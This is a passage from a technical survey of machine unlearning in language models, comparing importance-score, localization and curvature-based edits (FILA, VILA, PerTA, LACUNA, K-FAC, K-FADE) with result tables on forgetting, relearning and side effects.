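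Repeating the run also works with any optimizer, whereas the probes depend on SGD. Under SGD, doubling a nudge roughly doubled its effect throughout the run, but under Adam this held for only about ten steps. Su and Zhang didn't test the bounds with Adam or with fine-tuning of all the weights.

### Ranking what a model will forget

A developer who only needs to know which examples are most at risk needs only a ranking. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, studied which examples a model forgets after very small edits. They fine-tuned BART0 and FLAN-T5, older models with 0.4 to 3 billion weights, to correct one wrong answer at a time. Then they checked which earlier examples the model now got wrong. These were typically 1% to 10% of the ones it had answered correctly before the edit.

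In one case, correcting FLAN-T5 on a multiple-choice question about research methods made it wrongly label two questions about losing weight quickly as "not duplicates". The correction had lowered the scores of "not" and "duplicates" by more than 3 on the research question, where the model had practically no chance of producing either word. A much smaller drop carried over to the weight-loss question, but it was enough to reverse the order of the two words because they had been almost tied there.

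Jin and Ren built predictors from this observation and compared them with simpler and more flexible ones. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged examples that the model forgot with the share of forgotten examples that the predictor flagged. A perfect predictor scores 100.

| Basis of the prediction | BART0, all weights trained | FLAN-T5 (0.8B), all weights trained | FLAN-T5 (0.8B), last layer trained |
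|---|---|---|---|
| How often earlier corrections damaged the example | 55.8 | 48.4 | 60.0 |
| Carried-over score changes, fixed formula | 43.3 | 12.7 | 68.4 |
| Carried-over score changes, learned formula | 57.2 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| Learned similarity between examples, plus past damage | 67.2 | 51.5 | 67.8 |

The fixed formula comes from the same first-order theory as the tangent kernel. It is accurate to first order when only the last layer changes, and it predicted well in that case. When every weight changes, the correct kernel takes too much compute to calculate, and the simpler substitute predicted badly. The learned similarity did best overall, but on FLAN-T5 with all weights trained it beat a simple count of past damage by only three points. It also transferred poorly to new kinds of tasks. On BART0 it scored 75.1 on familiar kinds but 50.1 on new ones, where the simple count scored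 46.2.

Jin and Ren later studied whole fine-tunes instead of single corrections in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024). They fine-tuned OLMo-7B separately on 85 tasks and measured how much each fine-tune raised the loss on each of about 140,000 pretraining documents. They put the results in a table with a row for each task and a column for each document. If every entry were the task's severity times the document's fragility, the same documents would always have the largest loss increases, whatever the model learned. This product explained more than half of the variation in the table, and a sum of three such products explained at least 69%.

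One method measures how training on a new task affects 30 examples, then predicts the effect on the rest, much as a recommender system fills in a viewer's missing film ratings. On an instruction-tuned OLMo-7B, its best version predicted which answers would go from right to wrong with an F1 of 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. A simpler prediction that just added one number for the task and one for the example scored 55.8, so most of the accuracy came from knowing which examples tend to go wrong whatever the task. On unfamiliar kinds of tasks, the best F1 was 44.1.

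This method also needs more than the starting weights, because its 30 entries come from a finished run or, in a less accurate version, from the first tenth of one. It is mainly a quick way to find damage without testing every example.

Gradients barely predicted forgetting on OLMo-1B. The dot product between a task's gradient and a document's gradient had a correlation of only 0.06 with forgetting, and the correlation was −0.003 when Jin and Ren replaced the task's gradient with the actual update. This second dot product is the first-order term of the loss expansion, so that term failed even when Δ was known. However, Jin and Ren compressed the gradients by random projection, which adds some noise, and they didn't test the curvature term. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found a clearer effect when a model learned new facts. Among known facts whose gradients conflicted with the new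 ones, forgetting was concentrated in the most strongly conflicting third. Gradients may therefore be informative at the extremes, even if they are little help for a typical document.

The sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, one of the cruder importance measures, can't distinguish between edits, but it might estimate the general fragility that accounts for much of the table. Jin and Ren didn't test this.

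### Learning from earlier runs

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) had much more success with a short trial run because they also learned from many finished runs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times with LoRA and trained a predictor of the final MMLU score, using 14 features of the training data and 10 measurements from the first 100 steps. On 370 new runs, the predictor's root-mean-square error was 1.47 percentage points, compared with 7.43 for extrapolating the early loss in a straight line. Using only the data features or only the trial-run measurements gave an error of about 3.4 or 3.5 points.

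The two most influential inputs were the steadiness of the loss and flatness, estimated by disturbing the weights during the trial and measuring the change in loss. So a curvature-like measure can help a forecast even if the second-order formula is inaccurate, provided past runs show how to interpret the measure. However, the predictor has to be retrained for each model. With only 400 runs of Llama-3-8B, the error was 5.02 points.

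Simpler early signals are also somewhat predictive. In image classifiers, *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) found correlations of 0.30 to 0.45 between an example's loss after five passes through the data and how quickly the model later forgot it. The correlations were almost as high when the early loss came from a run with a different seed. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, rank the forgetting risk of different training texts for a given model without a trial run. They do this by counting tokens, because much of the forgetting they observed came from the output weights of tokens missing from the new text.

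### Runs that are meant to travel far

All of these forecasts concern unintended forgetting. In a removal, the developer wants the margins of the target facts to fall below zero, so the run has to go well beyond the region where a local approximation is accurate. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examined models along the straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones. For much of the way the model behaved like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only past some threshold. The model also stopped reproducing the target text before it lost the underlying knowledge. A trial run that stopped early could therefore suggest that the edit was failing, or that it had removed more knowledge than it had.

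Side effects can also appear late and then disappear. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that trains a model on its own answers until its answers to questions about the material to be forgotten collapse. In Phi-1.5, a small model, the collapse could come as late as the eighth pass through the data. General performance dropped during that same pass and quickly recovered afterwards. A forecast extrapolated from earlier passes would miss the drop, and one extrapolated from the collapse would greatly overestimate the lasting damage.

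Even a correct forecast of how far the weights will move wouldn't tell us how complete the removal is. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used NPO and RMU to remove facts about invented authors from a one-billion-weight Llama model. The two methods moved the weights almost equally far, by 0.75 and 0.77. (These distances aren't comparable with Su and Zhang's, which cover only a few LoRA directions.) After retraining on both forget and retain data, the NPO model scored 0.33 and the RMU model 0.74 on a measure of how much of the removed text they could reproduce.

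Local forecasts are more likely to work for knowledge that the edit is meant to spare. Su and Zhang came closest to testing a removal when they taught models false statements about other subjects. In that experiment, the complete bound never failed on new starting points, but it certified only 3% of the facts in Qwen3-0.6B and 10% in Llama-3.2-1B. The bound also can't show that a removal will succeed, because it is an upper limit on forgetting, and a model that forgets nothing is still within that limit.

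A developer who kept records of enough finished removals could add them to Jin and Ren's table. Two of their checks are encouraging. Mixing old documents into the training, much as a retain set does, only mildly changed which other documents suffered. The correlation between runs with and without this mixing was about 0.8, compared with 0.94 for two runs that differed only in their seed. More aggressive training, with the learning rate raised from 0.000002 to 0.000005, also made the pattern simpler, increasing the share of variation that three products could explain from 75% to 96%. But Jin and Ren didn't study intended forgetting. A removal targets one subject, so more of its damage may depend on what that subject is, and a document's general fragility can't predict that part of the damage.

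## Do importance scores find the weights that hold a capability?

Many unlearning methods use importance scores to decide which weights to change, on the assumption that the weights with high scores for a capability are the ones that store it. If that is true, changing only those weights should remove the capability and leave others intact, and a developer could forecast much of the result from the scores alone.

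Gradient-based scores measure sensitivity, and a model can be sensitive to weights that store nothing. Suppose part of a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both inputs are 1 when the model reads a virology question. Both weights started at 0, and training on virology raised w₁ to 2 but left w₂ unchanged. The slope of the output with respect to each weight equals that weight's input, which is 1 for both, so the two weights get the same score.

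An edit can bring the output to 0 by returning w₁ to 0 or by lowering w₂ to −2. Lowering w₂ leaves what the model learned in place, so any prompt with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 still produces an output of 2.

We can forecast breadth without knowing where anything is stored, because the second-order estimate requires only the sensitivity of the medical loss to each weight that the edit changes. To forecast completeness, we have to distinguish an edit that resets w₁ from one that merely cancels it.

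### What the scores add to an edit

Selective Synaptic Dampening, from Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, edits image classifiers without any further training. Let Fᵢ be the diagonal Fisher score of weight i on all the training data, and let F_fᵢ be its score on the forget set. If F_fᵢ is greater than αFᵢ, the method multiplies the weight by

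β = min(λFᵢ / F_fᵢ, 1)

and otherwise leaves it alone. The settings α and λ control how many weights shrink and by how much. With λ = 1, a weight that is 50 times as important to the forget set as to the full data keeps 2% of its value. Foster and colleagues also considered setting every weight with a nonzero forget score to zero, but this would ruin the classifier because most weights matter at least a little to both sets.

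The method was about as effective at forgetting as methods that retrain the network. An earlier Fisher-based method, which adds noise to all the weights, performed worse and took 50 to 250 times as long. These comparisons don't show whether the scores found the right weights. Testing that would require a control that shrinks the same number of randomly chosen weights by the same factors.

FILA makes a comparison with and without scores possible for language models. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, score each weight by the ratio

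Mᵢ = F_fᵢ / F_rᵢ

where F_rᵢ is its empirical Fisher score on the retain set. They use the ratio to set up a LoRA adapter, which consists of two small matrices, B and A. An ordinary adapter adds nothing to the model at first. FILA chooses B and A so that their product BA closely matches the original weights W where M is high. It then freezes W − BA and trains the adapter, so the model starts out unchanged but its trainable part contains the weights that seem to matter most to the forget set.

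Cha and colleagues tested FILA with gradient difference and with their own inverted hinge loss,

1 + p(correct token) − p(most likely other token)

which has a limit, unlike gradient ascent. They removed 32 memorised passages at a time from GPT-Neo models, stopping when a model reproduced the passages no better than text it had never seen. They measured damage by perplexity on the Pile, a large text collection.

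| Model (perplexity before) | Forget loss | Passes needed, ordinary adapter | Passes needed, FILA | Perplexity after, ordinary adapter | Perplexity after, FILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M (17.8) | Gradient difference | 8.6 | 7.4 | 129.4 | 89.5 |
| 125M | Inverted hinge | 11.4 | 6.0 | 32.9 | 24.0 |
| 1.3B (11.5) | Gradient difference | 19.3 | 7.8 | 31.8 | 54.5 |
| 1.3B | Inverted hinge | 20.0 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.7 |
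| 2.7B (10.4) | Gradient difference | 14.0 | 6.8 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| 2.7B | Inverted hinge | 17.8 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 16.0 |

FILA made forgetting faster in every case, but with gradient difference it increased the damage to the two larger models. Cha and colleagues explain that FILA accelerates whatever the loss does, including the collapse that gradient ascent causes. An adapter with more influence over the model could do this without containing the right knowledge. Part of the gain may also have nothing to do with Fisher scores, because FILA would still move the strongest patterns of each weight matrix into the adapter if every ratio were 1.

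VILA corrects FILA's scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fisher Information Estimation and Efficiency for LoRA-based LLM Unlearning*, replace the average squared slope with the variance of the slope:

average of g² − (average of g)²

VILA argues that Fisher information equals the variance of the gradients only if their average is zero, which isn't true of a forget set. The average would be zero for the true Fisher information, which is computed over the model's own outputs. VILA also estimates the scores from the gradients of a small adapter. When the forget set was 10% of TOFU, the whole procedure took 0.36 GPU-hours, compared with 9.22 for FILA and 2.08 for retraining the model without the forget set.

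In the table below, TOFU's forget quality is the logarithm of a p-value from a test that compares the edited model with one trained without the forget set. The best possible value is zero. WMDP scores are accuracies on the biology questions, so lower scores mean more forgetting. Kim and colleagues chose settings that kept at least 95% of each model's general performance.

| Forget loss | TOFU 10%, ordinary adapter | FILA | VILA | WMDP biology, ordinary adapter | FILA | VILA |
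|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | −16.61 | −17.27 | −1.18 | 55% | 61% | 37% |
| NPO | −13.84 | −11.06 | −4.59 | 57% | 61% | 35% |
| Inverted hinge | −7.70 | −0.47 | −0.40 | 60% | 61% | 48% |

The unedited models scored −19.31 on TOFU and 64% on WMDP biology. VILA's gains were large, but FILA did worse on biology than using no importance scores. On the WMDP cybersecurity questions, no method moved accuracy far from the original 44%, and VILA was within a percentage point of the ordinary adapter with every loss function.

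It is unclear whether VILA works by finding the weights that store a capability. If every forget example has the same slope for some weight, the variance is zero and VILA scores the weight as unimportant, even though moving it would raise the loss on all of them. Kim and colleagues also tried the opposite, scoring weights by the size of the average slope, which is the part VILA subtracts. On Phi-1.5 with gradient difference, forget quality averaged −7.45 with this score, −7.32 with VILA and −8.75 with FILA. With the inverted hinge loss, VILA was clearly better, at −1.28 against −3.27. So the choice of score can matter, but two nearly opposite scores worked about equally well with gradient difference.

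### How much comes from a smaller edit?

PerTA uses scores to scale an edit that another method has already calculated. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, start with task arithmetic. This method fine-tunes a copy of the original pretrained model on the forget set alone, measures how each weight changed, and subtracts that change from the model that needs editing. The subtraction often removes too much. PerTA multiplies the change in each weight by one of

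|g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|) or g_f² / (g_f² + g_r²)

where g_f and g_r are the weight's slopes on the forget and retain sets. If g_f is three times g_r, the gradient version keeps 75% of the change and the Fisher version keeps 90%. If g_r is three times g_f, they keep 25% and 10%. As written, the Fisher version squares the average slope instead of averaging the squared slopes, so it uses exactly the quantity that VILA removes.

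Cai and colleagues also tested a version with no scores that simply halves the whole change. These are the results for a one-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU:

| Change subtracted | Forget quality, 1% forgotten | 5% forgotten | 10% forgotten | Utility, 10% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | −0.39 | −5.62 | −12.51 | 0.451 |
| Half of it | −1.45 | −1.25 | −2.76 | 0.548 |
| Gradient weights | −0.29 | −0.66 | −1.11 | 0.542 |
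| Fisher weights | −0.58 | −0.34 | −1.69 | 0.548 |

For the two larger forget sets, halving the change improved forget quality 83% to 90% as much as PerTA did, with utility at least as high, so most of PerTA's advantage there comes from making a smaller edit. The scores still help, especially for the smallest forget set, where halving made forgetting worse. The gradient weights gave the best forget quality at 1% and 10%, and the Fisher weights at 5%, so neither version is consistently better.

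Cai and colleagues also tested random multipliers, which did badly and varied a lot between runs. At 5%, the forget quality was −7.26 with a standard deviation of 3.28. The large variation suggests that each run used a single random multiplier for the whole model, so this probably isn't a test of random weight selection. If each of a billion weights had its own random multiplier, the runs would have been almost identical.

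### Editing somewhere else

Doubts about the link between storage and editing go back to work on changing single facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, could already complete correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, which scrambles the subject of a sentence, restores the model's original activations at a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They then used the editing method ROME to replace each fact by changing one layer.

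The tracing results did not help identify which layer to edit. At layer 6, the standard choice, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, although success averaged 99%, which left little variation to explain. In most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Edits also succeeded more than 96% of the time at every other layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

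Hase and colleagues looked for the connection in variants of the task, including erasing a fact. They found a clear link only for a task designed to resemble causal tracing, and even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing to choose one. They tested whole layers and activations, so their results are only indirect evidence about scores for individual weights.

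*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on unlearning. It focused on value vectors, the rows of the second weight matrix in each feed-forward layer. The layer's output is a sum of these vectors, each multiplied by an activation, and earlier research suggests that they store facts. The paper used each of three existing methods to select the 10% of value vectors that seemed most relevant to a TOFU forget set. It then applied NPO to only those vectors or, as the random control, to only a random 10%.

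Because more forgetting usually means more damage, Lee and colleagues compared the whole trade-off between the two. They blended the edited weights with the original ones in different proportions and measured the area under the curve of forgetting against retention, where a larger area is better. They also recorded forget quality at the point where the model kept 95% of its utility.

| Vectors chosen by | Area, Llama-3.1-8B | Forget quality, Llama | Area, OLMo-2-7B | Forget quality, OLMo |
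|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random choice did best in every column. None of the three methods uses Fisher scores. MemFlex compares gradients on the forget and retain sets, and WAGLE combines gradients with the weights' values and one overall estimate of curvature. WAGLE was designed to score individual weights, so Lee and colleagues repeated its original procedure, which edits the top-scoring 80%. WAGLE had an area of 0.532 and a forget quality of −13.54, compared with 0.536 and −11.40 for a random 80%.

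To test whether these methods had failed only because they chose the wrong vectors, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew where the knowledge was. They first trained all of each model's weights on the retain set, then trained only a random 10% of the value vectors on the forget set. Finally, they unlearned the forget set twice, once by changing the vectors that had learned it and once by changing a different random 10%.

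Knowing the right location made no statistically significant difference in any of the 16 comparisons, which covered four unlearning methods, two models and both measures (all p > 0.3). The right location had the better average in nine of the 16, about what chance would give. With only five runs per setting, the test could have missed a small advantage, but probably not a large one.

To check whether the unlearning losses were too indirect to benefit from the right location, Lee and colleagues also trained the edited Llama model to match, layer by layer, the feed-forward outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set. Changing the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones. As in the two-weight example, changes to weights that didn't hold the knowledge could cancel it. But these tests measure only outputs, so they don't show whether the cancelled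 knowledge would be easier to bring back.

### LACUNA

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, July 2026) adds that check with a testbed that puts personal data about invented people into known weights of OLMo models with one and seven billion weights. The researchers divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and gave each group its own randomly scattered 5% of the eligible weights. They then continued pretraining the models on a mixture of ordinary text, the profiles, and questions about them. Training on ordinary text could change every weight, but training on text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models didn't memorise the data reliably.

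Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three supplied the retain set. For each of four fields (email address, birth city, phone number and driver's licence), Boglioni and colleagues selected 100 profiles to forget and 100 to keep, all of which the model had memorised. In every test, the answers to keep came from a different field than the answers to forget.

They measured an edit's precision by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scores higher than one from outside them. A weight's score measures how much the edit changed it, or how far the edit reversed the change made by training on the profiles. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each edit they tried several scores and reported the highest AUC, so the results overstate the methods' precision.

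The tests covered SimNPO, MemFlex and AlphaEdit, which changes chosen layers while trying to leave other knowledge intact. They also included OracleGrad, which is gradient difference restricted to the weights that learned the forget set. These are the results for removing email addresses, where recall is the share of answer tokens that the model still predicts correctly:

| Model | Method | Recall, forget set | Recall, retain set | Change in MMLU (points) | AUC |
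|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B | OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 7B | SimNPO | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B | OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

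Across all four fields and both sizes, SimNPO's AUC was between 0.512 and 0.516 and OracleGrad's was between 0.910 and 0.915. SimNPO therefore removed most of the email addresses while hardly favouring the weights that had learned them. As a side effect, it lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the field, but the 1B model's by no more than 3.

An edit can score well without targeting the right weights. On the 7B model, MemFlex matched OracleGrad on recall and MMLU even though its AUC was exactly at chance. It did cause damage that recall doesn't measure. The average probability of the correct answers on the retain set fell to 0.0%, compared with 99.9% under OracleGrad. The correct tokens were still the model's top choices, but only by a narrow margin.

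Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning would bring the removed data back. They fine-tuned each edited model on a separate set of profiles and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's details leaked in 200 attempts. For email addresses, OracleGrad leaked least, SimNPO somewhat more, and MemFlex and AlphaEdit far more. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted leakage as well as OracleGrad did, even though it edited mostly the wrong weights. The two methods also tended to leak the same people's details, which suggests that some profiles are hard to remove whichever weights are edited.

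LACUNA's storage is also artificial, because information about the people to be forgotten and the people to be retained sits in separate weights. An edit directed at the first set can therefore leave the second alone. Ordinary models have no such separation, and knowledge of medicine and virology probably shares many weights. Boglioni and colleagues note that memories in ordinary models may not be very localised.

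### The right weights or just fewer weights?

OracleGrad's advantage over SimNPO could come from its different loss, from being able to change only 15% of the eligible weights, or from those being the weights that learned the data. LACUNA doesn't include a control that restricts OracleGrad to an equally large set of wrong weights. Lee and colleagues ran that control but didn't test relearning. Running the control and then testing relearning would show whether editing the right weights makes a removal last.

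On ordinary output tests, the evidence favours the simpler explanation that restricting or shrinking an edit helps, wherever it acts. Lee and colleagues found that random vectors did as well as chosen ones, and halving the edit gave most of PerTA's gain on larger forget sets. VILA provides the best evidence for the scores, with large gains over both FILA and an ordinary adapter. Comparing it with a version that shuffles the same scores among the weights would be a fair test of how much their location contributes.

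Location may matter more for whether the knowledge comes back. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo et al. (2025) restricted edits to the components that look up a fact, and found that the removal held up better under different question formats and resisted relearning. They located the lookup for facts about athletes partly by training simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at different layers. They compared these edits with edits restricted to components that causal tracing and a similar method selected for their effect on the output, so restriction alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

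*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It identifies vectors in two open models that encode particular concepts, and finds that existing unlearning methods barely change these vectors and mostly suppress their effect. Directly deleting the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks that try to recover it.

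None of these studies located knowledge with Fisher scores, and LACUNA didn't benchmark them. A simple test, with no edit required, would be to compute Fisher scores for LACUNA's models on the forget set and calculate their AUC against the known locations. The result would probably be close to 0.5, which is chance. In a linear layer, a weight's gradient depends on its input and on the gradient at its output. Because LACUNA scattered the weights that learned the data at random, they share inputs and outputs with many weights that didn't learn it. Scores that compare the model with an earlier checkpoint might do better, because they could show which weights had changed, but developers don't always have an earlier checkpoint.

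## What do edits built from curvature remove?

Some edits replace most of the training run with a formula. The developer measures curvature on data the model should still handle, then uses it to calculate the weight change Δ. This makes forecasting easier because the developer knows Δ, or at least its likely size in each direction, before applying it.

### Noise where the retained data allow it

An early example is Fisher forgetting, from Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. They wanted to make an edited image classifier indistinguishable from one that had never seen the forget set. If the loss on the retained data were exactly quadratic, a single Newton step (the inverse Hessian times the gradient, subtracted from the weights) would reach its minimum. They found that the diagonal Fisher scores were too crude for this step but good enough for adding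 noise, so they left out the step and only added noise. The noise on weight i has a standard deviation proportional to

Fᵢ^(−1/4)

where Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher score on the retained data. A weight with a score 10,000 times lower gets 10 times as much noise. (An exponent of −1/2 worked better in practice, which makes it 100 times as much.)

The rule balances the information left about the forget set against the expected rise in the retained loss, ½ Σ Fᵢσᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise added to parameter i. The developer can estimate this rise before making the edit.

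Golatkar and colleagues removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10:

| Network | Error on forgotten class | Error on retained training images | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 14.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 100% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Gradient difference | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Fisher forgetting | 100% | 2.6% | 23.7% |

The test images include the forgotten class, so some of the added error is intended. Gradient difference looks better on these scores, but its network relearned the class very quickly. The Fisher network took longer, and its relearning time was closer to that of a network that had never seen the class. Fisher forgetting is the slower method that Foster and colleagues later compared with Selective Synaptic Dampening.

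### Deleting the flat directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used curvature to remove memorised text from OLMo-2 7B without a forget set. They ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model to fit the two K-FAC matrices, one for a layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs.

Each of these matrices has eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to each other, and each eigenvector has an eigenvalue that gives its strength. An output direction uᵢ with eigenvalue λᵢ and an input direction vⱼ with eigenvalue μⱼ together define one component of the layer's weight matrix W. The curvature along that component is λᵢμⱼ, and the amount of it in W is

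Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The edit ranks the components by curvature and keeps the highest until they account for 60% of the total. It sets Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest.

Merullo and colleagues look for memorised text in the flat directions, although earlier research found that the loss on a memorised example is unusually sharp. They explain that the sharp direction differs from one example to the next. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages. The loss on each has a curvature of 100 along a direction that no other passage uses, and a curvature of 1 along a direction that they all share. Averaged over the passages, the curvature is 0.1 along each passage's own direction and 1 along the shared one. Deleting the flattest directions would therefore destroy all 1,000 memories and keep what the passages have in common.

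The model's activations fit this account. At layer 22, memorised text activated the flattest half of the input directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, and ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorised text did.

The final edit changed two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25. The team compared it with deleting the weakest singular directions of the weights, which needs no data. They also compared it with Balanced Subnet, which uses labelled examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to remove.

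| Edit | Training passages recited | Historical quotes recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular directions | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Balanced Subnet did much worse on the quotes, which weren't among its examples. But the singular directions did almost as well as K-FAC, so curvature added little at this size. Curvature helped more in the one-billion-weight model, which still reproduced 27.7% of the quotes after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the singular-direction edit. The K-FAC edit also relies partly on labels, because the team chose the layers by testing edits on passages they knew the model had memorised.

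The researchers don't claim that the memories are permanently gone, and they expect that further training could bring some back. Shifting the position of the prompts raised the average length of the exact matches from 6.6 tokens to 13.3.

### Arithmetic and rare facts

The edit also damaged abilities that nobody had targeted. These are accuracies for the 7B model:

| Task | Before | After K-FAC edit | After Balanced Subnet |
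|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| OpenBookQA, with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| TriviaQA, with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Object counting | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

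Logical reasoning kept 95% to 106% of its original accuracy, and questions that came with a source text kept 93% to 99%. Recall of facts from memory kept 74% to 86%, and mathematics kept 66% to 74%. As with earlier edits, averaging hides most of these differences. The average score on BigBench-Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks that includes object counting and multistep arithmetic, fell by only 2.4 points.

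The damage to mathematics was surprisingly narrow. On one GSM8K problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word until the last sum, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Factual recall fell most for rarer kinds of facts. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original value.

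These results give reason to doubt any forecast that uses curvature averaged over general text. That average ranked the deleted directions as the least important in the layer, yet arithmetic and rare facts depended on them. The twenty million tokens of training text must have contained some arithmetic, but averaging it with everything else probably made the loss look flat along the directions arithmetic needs.

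### Could the team have known which tasks would suffer?

Merullo and colleagues looked for signs of the damage in the unedited model by measuring how strongly prompts from a task activated the flat and sharp directions, then comparing the results with those for memorised and ordinary text. Performance fell after the edit on simple arithmetic and TriviaQA, which were closer to memorised text on this measure, but not on OpenBookQA and Boolean expressions, which were closer to ordinary text.

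The paper describes the match with the damage as very close, but it shows only these four tasks and gives no correlation. A measure with no predictive value would separate the two damaged tasks from the two undamaged ones by chance one time in six. The paper also doesn't report any predictions made before the team had seen a task's result.

The idea is still worth testing on a larger scale. It requires only the unedited model and some prompts, without correct answers, so a developer could use it to rank thousands of kinds of user requests by risk. The BigBench-Hard and MMLU-Pro results already cover about 40 tasks and subjects that could be used to check the ranking.

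The second-order estimate would be a more direct forecast. Let A_c and G_c be the K-FAC matrices for text about one capability c, such as arithmetic. If the edit adds Δ to a layer's weight matrix, the curvature term for that layer is

½ tr(G_c Δ A_c Δᵀ)

where tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. Merullo and colleagues had everything they needed to calculate this for each task, but they don't report it. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether curvature measured on arithmetic alone would have predicted the collapse in arithmetic.

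### Gauss-Newton unlearning

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) uses curvature to unlearn a chosen target. Its method, K-FADE, limits how far the model's predictions on the retain set move from the original ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and positive otherwise. It therefore starts at its minimum and has no first-order term, so a small update Δ changes it by about ½ ΔᵀGΔ, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. For language models, G equals the Fisher matrix.

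For a given amount of movement, the forget loss rises most along G⁻¹g_f, the direction derived earlier for strong retain-set training. K-FADE moves along it directly, in a few large steps:

1. Fit K-FAC to the retain set at the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient g of the forget objective on one part of the forget set.
3. Calculate r = (G + λI)⁻¹g. The small damping term λI prevents enormous steps along directions that look almost perfectly flat.
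4. Add αr/√(g·r) to the weights, where α is the chosen step size.
5. Repeat with the next part of the forget set.

The division in step 4 fixes the predicted damage. If the damping is negligible, each step should change the retain-set predictions by ½α², whatever the forget set contains. The developer in effect chooses the predicted damage, and the update is calculated to match it.

For hazardous knowledge, the forget objective lowers log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct token. The gradient of this quantity with respect to the token's score is always 1, whereas the gradient of log p shrinks toward zero as the model becomes more confident in the token. The training signal therefore doesn't weaken for knowledge the model has learned well.

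McKinney and colleagues edited Zephyr-7B in eight steps, four for biology and four for cybersecurity. They estimated the curvature from 4,000 sequences of Wikipedia text. For cybersecurity, they added 4,000 sequences from a related retain set. They compared the result with RMU and ELM, which trains a model to give harmless but fluent replies on the target subject. MT-Bench scores conversation quality out of 10. The last column shows the average KL divergence per token on replies to 30,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

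| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

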